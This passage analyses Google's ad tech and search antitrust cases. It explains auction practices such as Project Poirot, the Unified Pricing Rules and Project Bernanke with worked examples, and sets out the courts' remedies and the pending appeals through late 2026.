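Google had a respectable reason for using Poirot. Most exchanges said at the time that they ran second-price auctions, in which bidders do best by bidding what an impression is worth, but some charged winners more than the second-highest bid. Suppose an advertiser bids its true value of $5 and the runner-up bids $3. In an honest second-price auction, the advertiser pays $3. If the exchange charges the full $5, the advertiser gains nothing from winning and would have done better to bid $4. Poirot tested exchanges to find those where lower bids saved money, then reduced DV360's bids there. Buyers call this bid shading, and it became normal once the industry had moved openly to first-price auctions.

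Judge Brinkema still found that the program moved spending by DV360's customers from other exchanges to AdX. Lowering DV360's bids on a rival exchange could easily cancel out the rival's lower fee. Suppose a DV360 customer would pay $5 for an impression that a publisher is offering on both AdX and a rival, and each exchange charges the winner its full bid. AdX keeps 20 percent and the rival keeps 10 percent. If DV360 bids $5 on both, the publisher would get $4.00 from AdX and $4.50 from the rival, so the rival wins. If DV360 lowers only its bid on the rival to $4, the publisher would get $3.60 there, so it sells through AdX instead. Any cut of more than about 11 percent in the bid on the rival would shift the sale to AdX.

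The effect on advertisers is less clear. They save money on the impressions they still win on other exchanges, and they have no reason to care which exchange gets the fee. Of all the practices described at trial, Poirot is the easiest to defend from the buyer's side, because a buying tool is supposed to look for low prices. But Google chose which exchanges to treat with suspicion while owning the largest one. An independent tool would have tested AdX in the same way, and would have risked its reputation with advertisers by favoring an exchange for any reason other than price.

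### Unified Pricing Rules

When AdX moved to first-price auctions in 2019, Google also limited how publishers could set their floors, the minimum prices they would accept. Many publishers had been setting higher floors for AdX than for other exchanges. Under the Unified Pricing Rules, publishers using DFP had to apply any floor they set for AdX to other exchanges too.

Publishers had several motives for the higher floor. It offset some of AdX's information advantage. It also kept some business going to other exchanges, which a publisher might want to preserve as a check on Google. And charging more to a buyer willing to pay more was profitable. Suppose AdX would pay up to $3.00 for one impression and only $1.00 for another, while the best rival would pay $1.50 for either, and each bidder pays no more than it needs to.

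| Publisher's floor | First impression | Second impression | Publisher receives |
|---|---|---|---|
| $2.00 for AdX, $1.50 for others | AdX pays $2.00 | Rival pays $1.50 | $3.50 |
| $1.50 for everyone | AdX pays $1.51 | Rival pays $1.50 | $3.01 |
| $2.00 for everyone | AdX pays $2.00 | Unsold | $2.00 |

With a single floor, this publisher has to choose between giving AdX a lower price and losing its sale to the rival. Most publishers would choose the lower floor, so AdX would win more impressions and pay less for them.

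Google said that setting different floors for different exchanges made little sense in a first-price auction. The same advertiser can often bid for the same impression through several exchanges. If AdX has a floor of $2.00 and another exchange has one of $1.50, the advertiser's software will buy through the cheaper exchange. The publisher then gains nothing from the higher floor, and everyone has to deal with more complicated pricing. Google also argued that a common floor is fairer to buyers.

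This argument works fairly well for DV360's customers, who could buy on many exchanges. It does not work for AdWords, whose advertisers reached these websites almost entirely through AdX and had no cheaper route. Publishers could not replace these advertisers' bids, so these were the buyers from whom a higher floor could raise more money. A lower price helps those advertisers, which gives Google a better argument than the one about tidiness. But it does not explain why the owner of the ad server should decide for publishers, who pay it to get them good prices. In May 2025 Google offered to drop the rules and let publishers set different floors for different exchanges and buying tools, which makes it hard to believe that the auction needed the rules.

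### Google's expert and the case for the rules as a whole

Google's main witness on auctions was Paul Milgrom, a Stanford economist who shared the 2020 Nobel prize in economics for work on auction theory. He testified that the changes were improvements of the kind a company makes as it learns from running auctions for customers. On this view, Dynamic Allocation was better than the waterfall, varying fees let AdX complete more sales, Poirot protected advertisers from misleading exchanges, and common floors made first-price auctions simpler.

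Each of these statements can be true, but they use different standards of comparison. First Look looks good next to a list of averages, and the first-price auction without Last Look was better than what came just before it. The government compared the rules with what publishers would have had if several ad servers had competed for their business. We can only guess whether that competition would have produced better rules, but header bidding is some evidence that it would have, because publishers built a fairer auction with poor tools and no help from DFP.

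Google could also argue that advertisers gained what publishers lost. With Last Look, an AdX advertiser paid $2.01 for an impression on which it might otherwise have bid $2.50. Under *American Express*, the credit card case that Google relied on, a court should look at both sides of an exchange, and a transfer from sellers to buyers is not obviously bad for competition. That argument does not apply to the varying fee. In the example with two impressions, AdX's advertisers pay $1.20 each time whatever the fee, and none of Google's additional 24 cents goes to them. The argument also leaves out the effect on other exchanges. An advertiser that saves 49 cents today may pay more later if the cheaper exchanges have lost the volume they need to keep investing.

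### Which rules the court held unlawful

In her legal conclusions, Judge Brinkema ruled that First Look, Last Look and the Unified Pricing Rules were anticompetitive acts that reinforced the tie. In its proposed remedies, Google offered to open AdX to other ad servers, end the Unified Pricing Rules and accept a court order against rebuilding any of the three practices. Google did not list dynamic revenue share or Project Poirot, which the judge had described in her findings of fact.

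There are reasons to treat those two differently. An exchange that lowers its fee to win a sale is competing on price, and the varying fee did harm mostly through the information Last Look supplied. An order against Last Look removes that information. Poirot operated in DV360, Google's buying tool for advertisers, and the government had not proved a monopoly in any market for buying tools. The findings about Poirot are still evidence of how far Google would go to move spending to AdX.

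The September 2026 remedies ruling keeps roughly the same division. The order bars First Look and Last Look for open-web display ads and ends the Unified Pricing Rules, according to PPC Land's *Judge spares Google's ad exchange and rewrites its auction rules instead*. It also limits how Google's tools can bid in favor of its own exchange. The Department of Justice presents that limit as one of the measures that go beyond stopping past violations, which fits the view that Poirot was not a violation.

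The distinction matters to companies seeking damages because they can rely on what the Virginia court decided against Google but have to prove anything else themselves. Their claims may also be too late, because federal antitrust law normally gives private plaintiffs four years to sue and Project Poirot began in 2017. PubMatic's *Amended Complaint* (2026) contends that the government's case suspended the deadline and that Google fraudulently concealed dynamic revenue share and Poirot from the companies they harmed.

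Publishers have got further. On 30 September 2026 Judge Kevin Castel, who is hearing the private cases in New York, allowed jury trials on the harm that Google's conduct around AdX did to them. The claims come to more than $3.2 billion, according to Claims Journal's *Google Faces $3.2 Billion Damage Claims on Ad-Tech Monopoly* (2026). About $1.7 billion of that is for a class of some 5,000 publishers, $900 million for USA Today Co. (formerly Gannett) and $600 million for the Daily Mail's owner. Antitrust law triples any damages a jury awards. The judge refused Google's request to throw out the class's calculations, but dismissed claims by some publishers that had used a different tool. Google says it will contest the rest. The sums suggest how a few cents per thousand impressions add up, although they are the plaintiffs' estimates and no jury has tested them.

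### Project Bernanke and the Texas suit

One of the best-known accusations about Google's auctions concerns Project Bernanke, apparently named after the former chairman of the Federal Reserve. Texas and a group of other states describe it as a secret program of 2013 in their suit over Google's ad tech, which they filed in December 2020, separately from the Justice Department's case. The State of Texas' *Second Amended Complaint* (2021) demands a jury trial. Judge Brinkema's ruling against Google does not rest on the Bernanke accusation.

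The accusation depends on a detail of AdX's old auction. AdWords chose among its own advertisers before it bid on AdX, so an ordinary second-price auction would have received only its highest bid and missed the competition inside AdWords. *Doubleclick Ad Exchange Auction* (Mansour, Muthukrishnan and Nisan, 2012) describes the exchange's solution, called the optional second price auction. A buying network could submit its second-highest bid along with its highest, and if the network won, the second bid counted in setting the price.

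According to the states, Google took advantage of the choice. Carrier Management (2021) describes a 2015 version of the program in which Google allegedly dropped the second-highest bids, pooled the money this saved, and used it to raise bids from Google Ads customers who would otherwise probably have lost.

Suppose two AdWords advertisers bid $10 and $8 for an impression on one website, and the best bid from any other buying tool is $5. Ignoring fees, the publisher should receive $8. If AdWords withholds the $8 bid, AdX charges only $5. According to the states, AdWords could still charge its advertiser $8 and put the $3 difference into the pool. On a second website, the best AdWords bid is $4 and another tool bids $7. The other tool should win and pay $4. With $3 from the pool, AdWords can match the $7 bid and win the impression.

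The two publishers together receive $12 either way, but the first loses $3 and the second gains $3 without either knowing it. The other buying tool loses an impression even though its customer would have paid the most for it. So the program could move business from other buying tools to Google's while leaving publishers' total income roughly unchanged. That would depend on Google spending the whole pool, which outsiders could not check.

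The states also claim that a Google program called Project Bernanke used data from publishers' ad servers to strengthen Google's buying tools, according to AdExchanger's *More Details Revealed On Project Bernanke And Jedi Blue*. ITPro's *Google secretly gamed its own ad system, lawsuit claims* reports that Texas compared this to insider trading, because Google could learn what other buyers were willing to pay and bid just enough to beat them. Google reportedly acknowledged in court documents that the program existed, but it denies the states' description. A spokesperson told Carrier Management that the lawsuit was "riddled with inaccuracies" and mischaracterized an improvement to the way Google optimizes advertisers' bids.

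Judge Sean Jordan, who is hearing the Texas case, refused to dismiss it in January 2025. That June, he ruled that a jury would hear antitrust claims by a dozen states and deceptive trade claims by 15, according to Bloomberg Law's *Google Must Face Jury on State Ad-Tech Antitrust Claims (1)* (2025). The deception claims could matter most for Bernanke. To win them, the states would have to show that Google misled publishers and advertisers about how its auctions worked, but not that it had a monopoly in the tools advertisers use, which the Justice Department failed to prove in Virginia.

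## What the search judgment requires

Judge Mehta found in August 2024 that Google's default contracts, which covered half of all US searches, illegally protected its monopoly. He decided on remedies in September 2025, and a final judgment that December set the exact terms. Google may still pay to be the default search engine, but it may not pay partners to exclude rivals, and its contracts for placement may last no more than a year. It must also give approved competitors some of its search data and supply them with results and ads.

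| Subject | Enforcers' request | Google's offer | Judgment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exclusive and bundled contracts | Ban | Ban | Ban, plus a one-year limit |
| Payments for search placement | Ban, with one exception | Allow | Allowed |
| Search data | Index, user and ads data | None | Some index and user data |
| Results and ads for rivals | Licenses for both | None | Five-year licenses for both |
| Chrome and Android | Sell Chrome now, and Android if other remedies failed | No sale | No sale |
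| Choice screens | Required on Google's products | None | None |
| Duration | Up to 10 years | 3 years | 6 years |

### How much proof each remedy needed

An antitrust remedy should end the illegal conduct, take away what the company gained from it and prevent a repeat. Google and the enforcers disagreed about how closely the enforcers had to link Google's monopoly to the contracts before the court could do more than ban the contracts.

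Google argued that the enforcers had to show but-for causation, meaning that it would have lost its monopoly without the contracts. It said they had fallen far short of proving this. Google already handled 80 percent of queries before the period at issue, and it said there was no evidence that any browser developer, phone maker or carrier had wanted a different default.

In his September opinion for the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia, Judge Mehta rejected that test. No one can reconstruct how search would have developed over ten years without the contracts, and Google's own economist, Kevin Murphy, testified that he could not describe such a world precisely. The history of the *Microsoft* case also counted against Google. The trial court there had not found but-for causation, yet the appeals court sent the breakup order back for reconsideration instead of ruling out a breakup.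 The appeals court later upheld a requirement that Microsoft disclose technical information to other software companies, without asking for but-for proof.

Judge Mehta followed the later *Microsoft* rulings, which require stronger evidence of causation for a harsher remedy. A reasonable inference of causation is enough to ban the illegal contracts. A breakup requires "a clearer indication of a significant causal connection" between the conduct and the monopoly. An order to share data requires evidence between those two standards.

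Judge Mehta found the evidence stronger than in *Microsoft*, because Google's contracts had held back established search engines, while Microsoft had attacked products that might have become competitors. But he credited Google's engineers with building the best search engine in the industry and blamed part of Bing's weakness on Microsoft's late start in phones. By his standard, the evidence justified making Google help its rivals but not breaking it up.

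The judge found that the contracts had given Google freedom from serious competition, scale and revenue. The limits on contracts address the lack of competition, and data sharing addresses scale. Google keeps the revenue and may use it to pay for new default placements, which is the enforcers' main complaint on appeal.

### New limits on distribution contracts

The final judgment of the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia bans the main conditions in Google's two Android contracts. Google may no longer tie the Play Store or any other app to its search app or browser, or pay manufacturers or carriers to leave out rival search apps or browsers. The same rules cover Google's assistant and chatbot.

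Google must also buy each placement separately. It can't make its payment for the search widget on a phone depend on what the manufacturer does with the phone's browser, or with any other phone. The judgment specifies that two Samsung Galaxy S25s are different devices, so Samsung could put Bing on some S25s and still collect Google's payments for the rest.

Suppose Google used to pay a manufacturer $6 a phone, but only if Google got both the widget and the browser default. A rival that wanted only the browser default had to offer more than $6, because the manufacturer would lose Google's whole payment. If Google has to price the two separately, at $3 each, the rival needs to offer only a little over $3.

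The judgment treats browsers similarly. Google may pay Apple to be the default in Safari, but may not require Apple to also use Google in Safari's private browsing mode or Siri, or to choose the same default for Macs and iPhones, as a condition of that payment. Apple could now make DuckDuckGo the default for private browsing alone, as DuckDuckGo once proposed, without losing what Google pays for ordinary browsing. Any default contract must also let Apple and other browser developers promote Google's rivals.

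The judge sided with the Justice Department and limited Google's default contracts to one year, according to Bloomberg Law's *Google Must Limit Default Contracts to One Year, Judge Rules* (2025). The old contracts ran for two to five years. Google had offered to let browser developers change their defaults once a year, but its contracts would have continued unless the partner decided to act. With an expiry date, the partner has to negotiate again, and a rival knows when to make an offer. The limit binds only Google, so a rival could offer Apple a longer contract if Apple wanted more certainty.

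These rules may change less than they seem to. Google told the court that it had already removed the exclusive terms from its contracts and that the market was therefore open. In September 2025, the judge noted that no rival had yet taken market share from Google.

### The data Google must share

An approved rival, which the judgment calls a Qualified Competitor, can obtain data from Google's index and data about Google's users at marginal cost, the additional cost of supplying the data.

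Google must give each qualifying rival the address of every page in the index it uses for web search. It must also identify the pages it considers duplicates and provide, for each page, the dates it was first found and last crawled, a spam score and a label for the type of device. The rival still has to crawl the pages and work out how to rank them. The list helps it decide which pages to crawl and how often, which is a large part of the cost of building an index. Google has 30 days to hand over the list once a rival qualifies. The judgment does not require updates, so the list will become less useful as the web changes.

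The enforcers had also asked for Google's own measures of each page's popularity and quality, and for its Knowledge Graph, a database of facts about people, places and things. Judge Mehta refused both requests because he had limited the data Google must share to what fit the illegal conduct. He also refused to make Google share data about its ads. He explained in December that the enforcers had not shown how the ads data would increase competition for text ads.

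The user data are the records that Google used to build two of its systems, Glue and RankEmbed. Glue logs what people search for and what they do on the results page, such as which links they click. RankEmbed is a machine-learning model that helps to rank pages by comparing the meaning of a query with that of a page. Rivals receive the data but not the systems. Google must supply the data at least twice, and the court will decide the exact number of times.

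Before Google shares any user data, the enforcers must choose privacy safeguards, which Google then has up to six months to put in place. The choice is difficult because the most useful queries are also the most revealing. For example, removing every query that fewer than 50 people have entered would protect someone who had searched for their own name and an illness, but it would also remove much of the data that smaller search engines lack. According to a Google document cited in the remedies opinion, rare queries made up about a third of all searches and 90 percent of distinct ones. The Cliqz study suggests that a strict rule could leave rivals with data on the common searches they already handle well. To account for this, the judgment makes the limit on the number of deliveries depend partly on how useful the data are after the safeguards are applied.

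A rival needs a license for all this data. The rival may not sell the data or pass it on without permission, and may use it only for a search engine, search text ads or a chatbot.

### Search results and ads for rivals

Google must also syndicate its results, which means supplying them for rivals to show in their own services, as Microsoft does for Yahoo and DuckDuckGo. The license lasts five years. For each query, a rival can get Google's ranked web results, its spelling corrections, and content such as maps, images and boxes of facts.

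In the first year, a rival may use Google's results for no more than 40 percent of its US queries. The limit then falls over the five years, at a pace the court has yet to set, so that rivals have to develop their own technology. Rivals choose which queries to send, so if rare queries are about a third of the total, as they are at Google, a small search engine could at first send all of them to Google and answer the common ones itself. Later it would have to answer more of the rare ones, and it could do so only if the shared data and its own growth had improved its results by then.

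Google supplies the results on ordinary commercial terms, so it can still profit from rivals, but it must give a Qualified Competitor terms at least as good as those its other syndication customers get. A rival can't pass the results on to another search engine. If Microsoft qualified, it could use Google's results on Bing, but DuckDuckGo could not get them through Bing and would have to qualify on its own. Google only has to answer queries from people in the United States, and it may refuse queries generated by software.

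A separate five-year license covers ads and has no 40 percent limit. A rival may mix Google's ads with its own or with another company's. In the earlier example of bidding for a browser's default, the rival could pay at most $14 per thousand searches, because it earned half as much per search as Google and lost 30 percent of the searches back to it. Suppose the rival now shows Google's ads, which bring in $40 per thousand searches on either company's pages, and keeps 70 percent of that, or $28. If it still loses 30 percent of the searches, it earns $19.60 for every thousand the browser used to send Google, more than the $14.40 Google was paying.

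Google could raise its offer only to the same $19.60, because losing the default would cost it less than before. It would still earn $12 from users who switched back and $8.40 from its share of the rival's ads. In this example, syndicated ads remove Google's advantage in bidding for defaults. In practice, the rival's pages would probably earn less per search than Google's, and the rival would also have to pay for any syndicated results.

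Syndicated ads do much less for competition in advertising. A rival that can fill its pages with Google's ads has less reason to recruit its own advertisers. Google may also use data from those ads to improve its ad systems, while the judgment strictly limits how it may use the queries that rivals send for search results.

### Who can become a Qualified Competitor

Any company that offers, or might start offering, general search, search text ads or a broad question-answering chatbot in the United States can apply. It must meet data security standards, agree to regular audits, pose no risk to national security and show that it plans to invest and compete. The enforcers decide who qualifies, in consultation with the Technical Committee, although Google had wanted the judge to decide.

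At a hearing in October 2025, the Justice Department's lawyer, David Dahlquist, urged Judge Mehta not to place too many limits on who could qualify, Courthouse News reports. The biggest disagreement was over Google's proposal to make companies requalify every year. Google warned that a company could get the data and then abandon its plans, or put its own name on Google's results. The enforcers called the requirement "unnecessary red tape" for obvious competitors such as Bing and preferred to investigate if they became suspicious.

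The judge sided with Google because an audit might find a problem only after a company had misused people's data. He expected Microsoft, DuckDuckGo and OpenAI to have no trouble qualifying again. Microsoft would probably gain less from the data than a much smaller company.

### The Technical Committee and how the remedies are going

The Technical Committee has five members, who are experts in fields such as software, economics and privacy. The Justice Department, the Colorado group of states and Google each choose one, and those three choose the other two. Members cannot have worked for Google or a competitor in the six months before they join, and cannot work for either until a year after they leave. Google pays for the committee, which can interview the company's employees and examine its source code.

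The committee monitors Google and advises the enforcers, but cannot punish the company. It investigates complaints and, at first, reports to the enforcers every three months. Courthouse News reports that Judge Mehta called the committee an "instrument" to help the Justice Department and was reluctant to referee small disputes. Google (2025) had complained that the enforcers' requests for reports, interviews and documents would be unlimited. The final judgment nonetheless lets the enforcers inspect Google's records and interview its staff, and gives the committee its own access.

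Most of the judgment took effect on 3 February 2026, 60 days after the judge entered it, and will expire six years later. Google and the enforcers can end it earlier if they agree that it is no longer needed. If evidence emerges that Google broke the rules, the enforcers have four years after the judgment expires to ask the court to extend it by at least four more years.

Google asked for a pause in January 2026, but the two sides were working out the committee's procedures that spring. The US District Court for the District of Columbia's *Order* (2026), issued on 29 May, settled how much Google could see of what other companies tell the committee. Google wanted everything the committee had considered in making a recommendation, but the judge limited it to information the committee had relied on for the important parts of the recommendation.

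The most sensitive documents are the business plans that rivals submit to become Qualified Competitors. The Colorado group wanted to keep the plans even from Google's outside lawyers unless the judge reviewed a plan and ordered its release. Google wanted those lawyers to receive the plans automatically. The judge adopted the Justice Department's compromise, which gives Google the information behind a recommendation only if Google believes in good faith that it needs the information to decide whether to object. Disputes over particular plans can go to the judge.

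By October 2026 Google had told Judge Mehta that the enforcers were trying to impose unreasonable measures beyond anything he had imagined in his remedies order, according to Law360's *Google Says DOJ Overreaching With Proposed Antitrust Fixes*. Such a dispute was likely because the final judgment left so much unsettled, including the privacy safeguards, the licenses, the pace at which syndication declines and the rules for disclosing ad auction changes. The enforcers propose many of these terms, and Google may object. Mehta said in December 2025 that he had resolved any remaining doubts about the terms in the enforcers' favor. But he had also cut back several of their earlier requests because the evidence did not support them, so Google has some reason to expect him to consider its objections to the details.

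### Why Google keeps Chrome and Android

The enforcers wanted Google to sell Chrome at once, since a new owner could have made another search engine the browser's default. They also wanted an order that would force Google to sell Android if the other remedies failed or Google evaded them.

Judge Mehta said the enforcers had "overreached" in seeking the sale of Chrome. Google had not used its ownership of Chrome or Android to impose the illegal restraints, which were terms in its contracts with other companies. The enforcers had not alleged that making Google the default in Chrome was exclusionary, although the judge accepted that it left rivals fewer ways to reach users. When courts have ordered breakups, the monopolies were usually built through mergers and acquisitions, but Google developed Chrome itself. The judge also required stronger proof of causation for more drastic remedies, and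 the enforcers did not have enough to justify a sale.

The enforcers argued that selling Chrome would open the market, and the argument has some merit. A remedy doesn't have to be limited to the assets a company misused, and Chrome is the largest source of searches that rivals can't bid for. But a sale would have forced Google to give up a product it had built and distributed legally, to fix a problem with contracts that the judge could ban directly.

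Judge Mehta rejected choice screens for different reasons. Higher courts have told judges to avoid dictating how companies design their products, and the enforcers had not shown that asking users to choose would increase competition. The experiment by Allcott and colleagues supports him on the second point, since hardly any Google users picked Bing when simply asked to choose. He cited an early version of the study in his remedies opinion as evidence that defaults keep people from learning about rivals, which a choice screen does little to change.

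The judge also refused several smaller requests. Google does not have to report its investments to the enforcers, stop favoring its own search engine in products such as YouTube, or fund a national campaign to tell people about other search engines. He rejected general bans on retaliating against partners and on evading the judgment as too vague for a court order.

### Why Google may still pay for defaults

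The payment ban was more closely related to the conduct the judge had condemned. He refused it mainly because it would harm companies that had not broken the law. He wrote that losing Google's money would have been "crippling" for some of them. Mozilla, which depended on Google for most of its budget, was the clearest case. Apple, Samsung and Motorola would have survived, but they too opposed the ban and said the money helped pay for product development. The judge thought the ban would also hurt consumers and competition in related markets, such as browsers and phones.

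A ban would also have forced partners to choose between keeping Google as the default for nothing and taking money from a search engine their users liked less. If most had kept Google, the company would have held on to its traffic and saved the billions it had been paying them, so a remedy meant to weaken its position might have made it considerably richer.

A good argument on the other side is that the payments can discourage partners from competing with Google. Eddy Cue of Apple testified at the remedies hearing that he could not disagree with the judge's finding that the payments gave Apple a reason not to build a search engine. He thought Apple was unlikely to build one anyway, because "Google does an amazing job." Vaheesan (2026), in *The Google Remedies Turn Landmark Verdicts Into a Whimper*, points out that Apple, Samsung and Verizon are rich enough to manage without the money. Vaheesan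 works at the Open Markets Institute, which filed briefs supporting the government in both Google cases.

The difference between Apple and Mozilla suggests a compromise in which Google could pay only the companies that depend on the money. The judge declined to consider such a partial ban because no one had given him enough evidence about it. He also thought competition from chatbots was a reason for caution, and said he was prepared to reconsider a ban if the other remedies did not restore competition.

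### The appeal over payments

The Justice Department and the states want the D.C. Circuit to send the question of a payment ban back to Judge Mehta. In their July brief, quoted in MLex's *US DOJ, states argue appeal of Google Search ruling* (2026), they say he "committed one legal error" by never deciding whether a ban was needed. They have good reason to call the mistake a legal one, because appeals courts usually defer to a trial judge's choice of remedy but decide questions of law for themselves. If the enforcers are right, the judge should have asked first whether competition could recover without a ban, and only then considered the harm a ban could do to others.

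Judge Mehta wrote that default status had brought Google monopoly profits, which it "used to lock in the next round of distribution agreements." The states build on this finding when they complain that Google can still buy defaults with the proceeds of its past conduct. In a separate brief, quoted in MLex's *US states argue Google Search antitrust remedies didn't go far enough* (2026), they call the defaults an "artificial distribution barrier" that the remedies fail to remove.

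Several outside groups have filed briefs on the same side. The American Antitrust Institute's *AAI Urges DC Circuit to Affirm Google's Liability but Strengthen Remedy* (2026) argues that the judge condemned payments for default status in his first ruling and then left them in place. This is only partly right, because he condemned contracts that made Google the exclusive default across a partner's products, and the judgment now requires Google to pay for each placement separately. But a browser's search box still has only one default, so whoever buys it shuts everyone else out of that box for a year. Eight economists, lawyers and technologists also support stronger remedies in the Knight-Georgetown Institute's *US v. Google Amicus Brief*.

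The American Economic Liberties Project's *Amicus Brief* relies on a 1961 Supreme Court decision involving the chemical company DuPont. The Court held that once the government has proved a violation, courts should resolve doubts about the remedy in its favor. The group says Judge Mehta did the opposite when he let the hope of competition from AI count against a ban. The Court also said that hardship to the company that broke the law is no reason to deny an effective remedy. Here, however, the hardship would fall largely on others, and under a 1911 decision, judges should limit injury to the public and respect other private interests. The appeals court may have to decide how much weight those interests deserve when the companies concerned, such as Apple, signed the illegal contracts and profited from them.

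Google mainly argues that no remedy is justified because it competed lawfully. In its 100-page opening brief, filed in May, it challenges the entire judgment, including the duty to share assets that took it more than two decades to build, according to PPC Land's *Google asks appeals court to throw out its entire search monopoly loss*. Google also argued before Judge Mehta that a ban on exclusive terms would be enough alone, because partners could then take the best offer for each placement. Google has a strong case for keeping the payments if the appeals court accepts that the exclusive terms caused the harm. But if the court finds that the payments themselves kept rivals out, the one-year limit will look inadequate, because Google can make the highest offer again every year.

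Sharma (2026) argues in *Search Remedies in Google Antitrust Case Can Work* that the remedies could succeed even if Google keeps its lead. The *Microsoft* rulings support that view because their test is whether rivals have a fair chance to compete, regardless of who wins. But a rival that can never outbid Google for a major default has little chance, so the price and quality of syndicated ads could matter as much as the contract rules.

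By 5 December 2026 there was no public report that the D.C. Circuit had heard argument or set a date for it, although both sides had asked for argument as early as 9 December. A win for the enforcers would probably not end the payments immediately, because Judge Mehta would first have to reconsider whether to ban them. He would then have evidence from at least a year of the remedies, including whether any partner had given a default to a company other than Google.

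## What the ad tech ruling requires

Judge Brinkema, like Judge Mehta, found that Google had broken the law but did not break up the company. Her two-page order of 2 September 2026 rejected three structural remedies and accepted, with changes, most of the conduct rules that Google and the enforcers had proposed. The 106-page opinion explaining the order became public on 16 September. Google keeps AdX, DFP and AdWords, but it must let publishers combine AdX and DFP with other companies' tools, and AdWords may no longer favor AdX or DFP.

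### Connecting AdX and DFP to rival tools

The tie worked because only DFP could get live bids from AdX. According to the Department of Justice, Google must now connect AdX to other companies' ad servers, and connect both AdX and DFP to Prebid, the free software that many publishers use for header bidding. With the new rule for AdWords, the ruling changes the path of an impression at four points:

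| Connection | Before | Under the ruling |
|---|---|---|
| AdX to other ad servers | No live bids | Live bids |
| AdX to Prebid | AdX took no part in header bidding | AdX bids alongside other exchanges |
| DFP to Prebid | Publishers entered header bids in fixed price steps | A direct connection that Google must support |
| AdWords to exchanges | Nearly all open-web bids went to AdX | No favoring of AdX or DFP |

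The first connection removes most of the penalty for leaving DFP, which was at least 25 cents per thousand impressions in the earlier example. An ad server that receives live AdX bids can compare them with other bids and earn the publisher as much as DFP does. A company like Kevel could then win customers with software that is only slightly better or cheaper.

The second measure helps both publishers that stay with DFP and those that leave. Publishers' own code would collect AdX's bid at the same time as other exchanges' bids, before any ad server is involved. A publisher could keep this arrangement if it changed ad servers, so switching would take less work.

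The third should end the rounding of header bids, which sometimes let AdX win with less than a rival offered. If the new connection passes on exact bids, AdX will have to beat the rival's actual bid. Montoya describes the general duty as making DFP work with other exchanges the way it works with AdX, which includes sharing real-time data with them.

Publishers run their own copies of Prebid and often modify them, so the rules have to specify which copies AdX must respond to. *DOJ seeks 6 months, Google 12, to open its ad exchange* (Rijo, 2026) reports that the two sides have agreed on two conditions. The copy must include the code Google publishes for the purpose, and the publisher must not have changed the copy in ways that would force Google to alter AdX or DFP, or that would degrade the information passing between them. Google may run a qualifying copy itself, which would suit small publishers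 without engineers but would also put Google back in charge of collecting its rivals' bids.

Google could connect AdX to rival ad servers and still make the connection of little use. When Google first offered to send AdX bids to all rival ad servers, Prebid objected that this did not mean sending all the bids. Every bid takes time and computing power, so an exchange has to choose which requests to answer. Rijo reports that the enforcers gave the court a longer list of ways Google could weaken a connection, including delays, altered information about the impression, different prices and limits on the number of bids. A delay would be especially hard for a publisher to interpret, because if an AdX bid reaches a rival's server a tenth of a second after the auction closes, the publisher sees only that AdX did not win.

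### What AdWords may no longer do

Opening AdX would achieve less if publishers could still reach AdWords advertisers only through AdX, because they would have to keep paying its 20 percent fee to get those advertisers' bids. The ruling bars AdWords from steering bids to Google's own tools unless doing so helps achieve the return an advertiser has asked for.

This rule could put more pressure on AdX's fee than anything else in the ruling. Suppose an AdWords advertiser pays $10 and AdWords keeps its usual $1.50. The publisher receives $6.80 of the remaining $8.50 if the sale goes through AdX, which charges 20 percent, and $7.65 if it goes through an exchange that charges 10 percent. As long as AdWords bids the same on both, the publisher will choose the exchange with the lower fee, so AdX will have to lower its own fee or lose the sale, even if the ruling doesn't cap the fee.

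The exception for advertisers' returns makes sense, because a buying tool should buy the impressions that bring its customers the most sales. But it is also the easiest part of the rule to abuse. Google's software predicts which impressions will lead to sales, and an outsider can't easily tell whether it favors AdX because ads do better there or because Google owns it. One test would be to offer the same impressions through two exchanges many times and compare AdWords' bids on each exchange.

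Montoya adds that AdWords is not allowed to build a direct bidding channel to DFP, though it may build one to Prebid. Without that ban, Google could have recreated the tie by having AdWords bypass AdX and send its bids straight to DFP. Publishers would again have needed Google's ad server to receive those bids.

According to the Department of Justice, Google offered some of these terms only when its executives testified at the remedies trial, and others only afterward. These later concessions included the commitment on AdWords bidding, wider coverage of ad space, an explanation of how its auctions work, and technical support and data for customers and competitors. But Montoya concludes from the same history that the judge mostly ordered what Google was already willing to accept.

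### An unfinished judgment

On 2 October the parties filed a 41-page draft of the final judgment. The judge had told them to include both versions of any provision they disagreed on, without arguing for either, so the draft contains many pairs of bracketed alternatives. She had not signed it when Rijo wrote about it on 6 October.

The enforcers want AdX open to rivals within six months, and Google wants 12. Google's wording would also let it take up to 24 months for publishers outside the United States, and longer if local law requires. The opinion applies worldwide, and the judge expects Google to carry out the remedies within 15 months. The judgment is to take effect 60 days after the judge enters it.

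The remedies will last six years. The enforcers had asked for 15 years, according to Montoya, or ten, according to Rijo. If the six years and the 15 months start together, publishers may have the full set of remedies for only four years and nine months. That is a short time in a market where customers rarely replace their ad server. Publishers also have less reason to switch if they expect Google to be free to close the connections a few years later.

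A court-appointed monitor and a technical committee will supervise Google, and the judge wanted selection to begin immediately. Google and the enforcers disagree about how much authority the monitor should have and who should get which data. These may be the most important disputes in the draft, because publishers never saw how AdX used the prices it received from DFP. Someone with access to the code and auction records would have to check that Google had stopped using them. The enforcers also want sections on enforcement and on their right to seek further relief, which Google left out as unnecessary.

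### What the ruling leaves out

The draft covers only open-web display ads, mainly those sold through auctions. It keeps the exclusions from the judge's 2025 market definition, which include mobile apps. A newspaper with a website and an app could therefore get live AdX bids through another ad server for its website but would have no such right for its app. If it wanted to manage both together, it might stay with DFP.

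The rule against steering applies only to AdWords, so it does not cover DV360, where Project Poirot lowered bids on rival exchanges but not on AdX. The other rules reduce the damage a similar program could do, because AdX no longer has access to rivals' prices before it bids. But a lower bid on a rival exchange would still shift the sale to AdX.

The rules for AdWords do not extend to DV360. A good reason for the difference is that AdWords bids gave AdX something other exchanges could not get, while DV360 already bought on many exchanges. The lack of a proven monopoly in advertisers' tools does not explain it, because that applied to both products, and the Department of Justice points out that the judge accepted that remedies can reach products outside the monopolized markets. Google wants the judgment to state that the rules for AdWords do not rest on a finding that AdWords has market power,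 but the enforcers left that statement out. The statement would not change how AdWords bids, but Google could quote it to companies suing over its advertiser tools.

The judge rejected nearly all the proposed rules against retaliation. Retaliation is a real risk for small companies, because many of the firms best placed to report a violation depend on Google for their income. Teads, an ad tech company that sued Google in August 2026, warned investors that Google, its largest business partner, might retaliate for the suit, according to Rijo. A general rule against retaliation is hard to enforce, and Judge Mehta had refused one in the search case as too vague. Without such a rule, the monitor is more important, because it does not have to sell ads through Google.

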